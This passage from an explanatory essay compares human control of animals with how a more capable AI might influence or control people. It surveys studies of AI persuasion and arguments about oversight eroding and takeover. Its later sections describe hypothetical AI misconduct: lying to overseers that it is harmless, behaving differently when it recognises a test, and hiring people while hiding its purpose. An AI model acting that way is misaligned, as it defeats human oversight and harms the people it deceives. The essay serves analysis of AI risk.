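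If every test takes the same time, a smarter agent finds its next productive idea π(β_high) / π(β_low) times as fast. Suppose β is 0.9 for the smarter agent and 0.1 for the other. When r = 0.1, the smarter agent's chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the other's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. When r = 0.5, the chances are 0.95 and 0.55, and the smarter agent is only about 1.7 times as fast.

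| Share of ideas that are productive | Average tests needed, β = 0.9 | Average tests needed, β = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 times |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |

As good ideas become rarer, the speed-up rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The smarter agent also still has to test its ideas, so if each test takes a month, it needs about a month for every discovery, however clever it is.

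Luuk ran simulations with 100 possible discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. When tests were quick and most ideas were useless, the more intelligent agent (β = 0.9) finished in 10.5 units of time and the less intelligent one (β = 0.1) in 90.3. Luuk then made ten key discoveries require an authorisation that took 20 times as long as a normal test. The times rose to 51.5 and 146, so the smarter agent was 2.8 times as fast as the other instead of 8.6 times. Luuk concludes that such delays slow the most intelligent agents disproportionately. That is true of the ratio between the two times, but the delays added about 41 units to the smarter agent's time and 56 to the other's, and the smarter agent still finished far ahead.

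### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling of 9 depends on the weaker agent keeping the same β however hard the problem gets. In real life, β should fall as problems get harder. A chimpanzee may pick a good stick for reaching food most of the time, but its chance of deliberately picking the right next step towards making a rifle is zero. When the weaker species can't understand the problem at all, β_low = 0 and the ratio becomes π(β_high)/r, so the model puts no ceiling on the stronger species' advantage. If one idea in 1,000 is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 is about 900 times as fast as one that picks at random.

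The model also gives both agents the same pool of ideas and the same tests, so a more intelligent agent can't think of something the other would never consider, answer ten questions with one experiment, or find a test that takes fewer resources. Luuk replies that new methods need testing too, but acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. Such improvements have helped people a lot in their dealings with animals. By using a caged population, for example, researchers could test a gene drive on mosquitoes within months, without releasing any.

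On some tasks, greater intelligence may stop helping beyond a certain point. Grace points out that no machine can play noughts and crosses better than a competent person, and suspects that AI can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. Clicker training may be similar, since an ordinary trainer with a good plan already succeeds with most animals.

The model doesn't cover two agents working against each other, and Luuk lists competitive races among its omissions. In a race, a moderate advantage in speed can be decisive. Suppose two rivals each test one idea per turn, with r = 0.1, and the first to find a productive one wins. The agent with β = 0.1 comes first only about 2% of the time.

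More agents can make up for this. If one idea in ten is good, 23 agents that each test a random idea have the same 91% chance of at least one success as a single agent with β = 0.9. If one idea in 1,000 is good, matching the single agent takes about 2,300 agents. Rabbits outlasted myxoma virus in roughly this way, because their immune systems varied and each one served as a test.

Thinking ahead can be a disadvantage in some contests. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly locked the steering wheel will beat a rational opponent, whose best remaining choice is to swerve. The staff at the Uluwatu Temple are in a similar position to the rational driver, because they can't persuade a macaque to return a phone without giving it something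 in return.

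## What carries over to AI and humans

If a person had stolen the phone at Uluwatu, the staff could have threatened to call the police, but a macaque wouldn't understand the threat. People and AI share a language, and several other factors that determined how well people managed animals are also different with AI. The table shows which side each factor favours when the more capable party is an AI.

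| Factor | Between people and animals | Between a more capable AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| Shared language | Almost none | Helps both sides |
| Knowledge of the other's mind | People learned it slowly, by watching | Probably favours the AI |
| Command of the surroundings | People built the fences and chutes | Favours people for now |
| Something to offer | Mostly food | Favours the AI if it controls money or services, and otherwise its owners |
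| Speed of adaptation | People usually invented faster, but pests sometimes evolved faster | Favours the AI |
| Bodies and tools | People had hands, tools and helpers | Favours people for now |
| Ability to notice, organise and retaliate | Animals had little of it | Favours people, if they notice in time |

### What language adds

MIRI argues that people are easier to influence than cats because people routinely act on abstract ideas. An AI could persuade, hire or blackmail someone using only text. With an internet connection it could also trade shares, rent computers and make phone calls, so having no body would limit it much less than the example of Hawking and his cat suggests.

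Language also gives people defences that animals don't have. Rats don't seem to warn each other about poison, but a person who spots a fraud can warn millions of others who haven't encountered it. People can bargain with an AI, and if Katja Grace is right about ants, an AI would have reason to trade with anyone who can understand an offer and has something useful to it. Before anything goes wrong, people can also pass laws about what AI companies may do.

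But language makes lying easy. An AI can tell the people overseeing it that it is harmless, which a tiger can't do, and they then have to decide whether to believe it.

### How persuasive is AI?

Since Barak and Edelman gave their sceptical example of the dog with a bone, researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness on tens of thousands of people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. They told 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations lasting nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. Compared with a control group, the persuasive conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's position. The researchers estimate that the best combination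 of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of later training. The researchers also trained a second AI to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger model, so a good method can make up for a lot of missing ability, as it does in clicker training.

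*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81.2% higher than with a human debater, which means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the personal facts, its advantage over people wasn't statistically significant. The study measured opinions only right after the debate, so we don't know from it how long the change lasted.

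The personal facts may not explain why GPT-4 did well. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and found no significant difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them (p = 0.07). In the much larger UK experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points on average.

The human debaters in that study were ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents. Its experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

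| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

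The AI's lead came mostly from the amount it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. So the AI doesn't seem to have understood the people it talked to much better than the debaters did. But an AI that only ties with champion debaters can still talk to a million people at once.

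### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion on a 100-point scale is very different from getting them to do something. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. They ran two experiments with 14,779 participants in total. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

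The conversations changed opinions most among people who hadn't supported the cause, but increased signing most among those who already had. This matches the distinction between changing what an agent wants and directing what it does. The AI got most of its signatures by using a motive that people already had, much as a beekeeper does with bees. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are also easy, so these results are weak evidence of whether an AI could get people to act against their own interests.

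### Fading effects and wary people

The effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In separate experiments on voters by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the change lasted for weeks, according to PsyPost. In September 2026, the team that had tested expert persuaders contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

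An AI could repeat the conversation cheaply, but people might not keep talking to it. The researchers paid their participants, who had few competing options during the study, much like a pigeon in a box with little besides two keys. The matching law suggests that an AI would get much less attention from someone who could watch football instead. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that people who dislike the idea of AI canvassing may avoid it, which would limit its reach.

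Unlike a cow about to meet a virtual fence, people can be warned before they talk to an AI, and some warnings make the AI less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that messages labelled as AI-written persuaded people about as much as messages labelled as human-written. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), warning people before they talked to an AI cut its persuasive effect by about 46%, in two American studies with 3,208 participants in total. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI also persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

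AI persuasion is weak control by the standards used for animals. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human. That is impressive for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, but the AI still failed to persuade more than half of these people, and most of the effect was gone within a year. Barak and Edelman were too sceptical that AI could out-argue people, but so far they are right that it can't make people believe just anything.

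### Minds, money and speed

The Brelands had trained thousands of animals and still didn't foresee that their pigs would start rooting at coins. An AI can learn about people much faster, because people have written so much about themselves and because one system can pool the experience of many. MIRI gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years. That makes 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's health service has in 3.6 hours, so a year of the service's records covers as many visits as one doctor would have in nearly 50,000 years. In persuasion, the professional canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, while the AI that picked persuasive replies had learned from 56,283.

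People can study an AI in ways that no pig trainer could study a pig. They can copy it, reset it, run the same test a thousand times and examine its internal calculations. But those calculations are hard to interpret, and an AI that has read about the tests may behave differently when it recognises one. So the AI probably understands people better than they understand it, and this advantage probably grows as the AI improves.

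An AI can offer people advice, software or company, which are worth more to them than a peanut is to a monkey. However, Grace points out that an AI's owners will probably collect its wages. Similarly, APOPO's rats find landmines, but the charity receives the donations. An AI without its own money would have to gain influence in other ways, such as by writing an advertisement that sells the product but also slightly serves the AI's own aims.

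People adapt more slowly than rats or AI. In the earlier example, rats took six generations to make a poison nearly useless, but six human generations take about 150 years. People would have to rely on learning and on warning each other, but even elite debaters didn't improve significantly after eight hours of coaching. When one copy of an AI learns a skill, the others can have it almost at once. Variety would help people, as it helped the rabbits against myxoma virus, so they would be safer if they didn't all rely on the same AI for advice.

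Slow breeding also makes humans easy to exterminate in one respect. Even the fastest-growing countries rarely grow by more than about 4% a year, so killing more than 3.8% of people each year (1 − 1/1.04) would shrink the population. For house mice breeding at their fastest, the figure is 97%. But with over eight billion people, 3.8% is more than 300 million deaths a year, and the survivors would know what was happening and fight back.

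### Bodies and retaliation

An AI runs on chips in buildings that people construct, power and repair. It could hire people to act for it, as MIRI says, but somebody working for an AI against other people might refuse, ask questions or go to the police. The AI would have to hide its purpose or find people who shared it. Keepers moving a sedated tiger don't have this problem, because a dart gun can't refuse and everyone carrying the tiger wants it moved. Robots would make the AI less dependent on people, but people would first have to build them and let the AI use them.

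No wolf knew that people were exterminating wolves across a continent, whereas humans can work out a plan against them from a few clues, tell everyone and respond together. Barak and Edelman name prevention and deterrence as defences that work against dangerous humans and might work against AI. Prevention includes locks and secure software, which AI tools could help people improve. Deterrence ensures that bad behaviour would leave an agent worse off, but it works only on an AI that has something to lose.

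The weak point in people's defence against AI is noticing when it misleads them. If they can't tell, they have no reason to organise against it. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. But journalists and officials have more time to check than someone in a 14-minute chat, so a society may notice false claims that individuals miss.

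### Who trains whom

When humans bred animals, as in the Siberian fox experiment, the more intelligent party chose the food, the fences and the breeding stock. Humans would start with similar choices over an AI more intelligent than they are, and could keep only the systems that were kindest to people.

People currently have all four kinds of control over AI. They can delete a system, restrict its access to the internet, give it instructions and retrain it to behave differently. They can also change the conditions it works under without making it less intelligent. For example, the researchers removed AI's lead over the coached debaters just by limiting the length and speed of its replies.

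Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI can decide which positions it argues for. In the near future, an AI's power over people may therefore mostly be power that some people have over others.

### Why people might stay in charge

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman say that the real contest would be between an AI with long-term plans and humans helped by AIs that do short tasks. They think the AI with long-term plans would have little advantage, because they doubt that extra intelligence helps much with long-range planning.

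They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and members of parliament 6.4. They argue that if long-range decisions rewarded this kind of ability most, the leaders should have scored highest. But as with salaries and elections, differences among people can't show what a far greater ability would be worth.

The extinction of the mammoths suggests another problem with this argument. Early hunters probably helped to cause it without planning beyond the next hunt. If AIs became very good at short tasks and people used them everywhere, their combined effect could be just as large without any AI having a long-term plan. Limits on planning make a deliberate takeover less likely, but they offer much less protection against unintended harm.

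Grace puts more weight on permission and trust. A person's power depends heavily on whether others will employ, pay and listen to them, and society may refuse to do this for AIs. Employers also have a reason to avoid workers whose motives they can't check. And people can use AI tools themselves, so the relevant gap is between an independent AI and a person with similar tools. Grace expects that gap to be smallest for large, slow decisions, where taking a minute to consult a tool makes little difference.

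These barriers hold only while people want to keep them. Grace says that an AI may be useful enough for employers to accept the risk, and she imagines persuasive AIs convincing people that AIs are an oppressed minority who deserve more power. Experiments since then make that easier to believe.

### Why control might erode

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training doesn't give people the control it seems to. *IABIED Book Review* summarises their case as follows. General intelligence is extremely powerful, as humans have already shown, and companies will probably build a superintelligence soon. But AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that training adjusts a system until it performs well, without its makers understanding what they have produced. The superintelligence will almost certainly have strange goals that leave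 no room for people, who will be unable to stop it.

The review supports the claim about goals with an experiment from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI usually ran to the end of the level and missed it. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so training didn't favor either goal. The Brelands had a similar surprise with their chickens, which performed perfectly in the cage but chased the ball once someone removed the cage.

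The coin example shows that training can go wrong, but not that it will almost certainly produce a murderous AI. More varied training, with the coin in different places, would have prevented that particular mistake. Grace adds that AI learns many complicated things well from examples. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but AI-generated faces almost never lack one. An AI might learn human values about as well, although checking whether an AI is kind is much harder than checking whether a picture includes a nose.

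Even if training works today, people may lose the ability to check its results. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers giving a superintelligence limited authority to govern. A parliament can hand decisions to a central bank because it can judge the bank's work and take the power back. This arrangement would stop working if the AI understood its overseers far better than they understood it. Separate safeguards would also begin to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to tell what the AI is doing.

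Suppose three inspectors each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all miss the same plans because those plans are too hard for any human to understand, one in ten gets through. Adding more checks could therefore give people false confidence, though Rost's argument is theoretical and assumes a superintelligence that already has authority.

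People already use AI to check AI. The 2025 persuasion experiments produced 466,769 factual claims, far too many for human fact-checkers, so the researchers had another language model rate their accuracy. In a sample, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. This method is sensible while experts can still judge the sample, but much less safe when they can't. The 2026 finding that people barely noticed false claims suggests that ordinary users already can't judge accuracy for themselves.

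AI could also gain power without deceiving anyone and without any single AI outthinking humanity. Companies staffed by AIs could outcompete those staffed by people by making better products more cheaply. MIRI's point about copying supports this, since such a company could add a thousand trained workers as soon as it had the computers to run them. The owners could still give orders, but each decision they made themselves might put them behind their competitors.

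Grace objects that similar arguments would also apply to existing corporations, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet haven't destroyed humanity. One reason they haven't may be that they are made up of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. A company made up of AIs might have no members willing to do these things.
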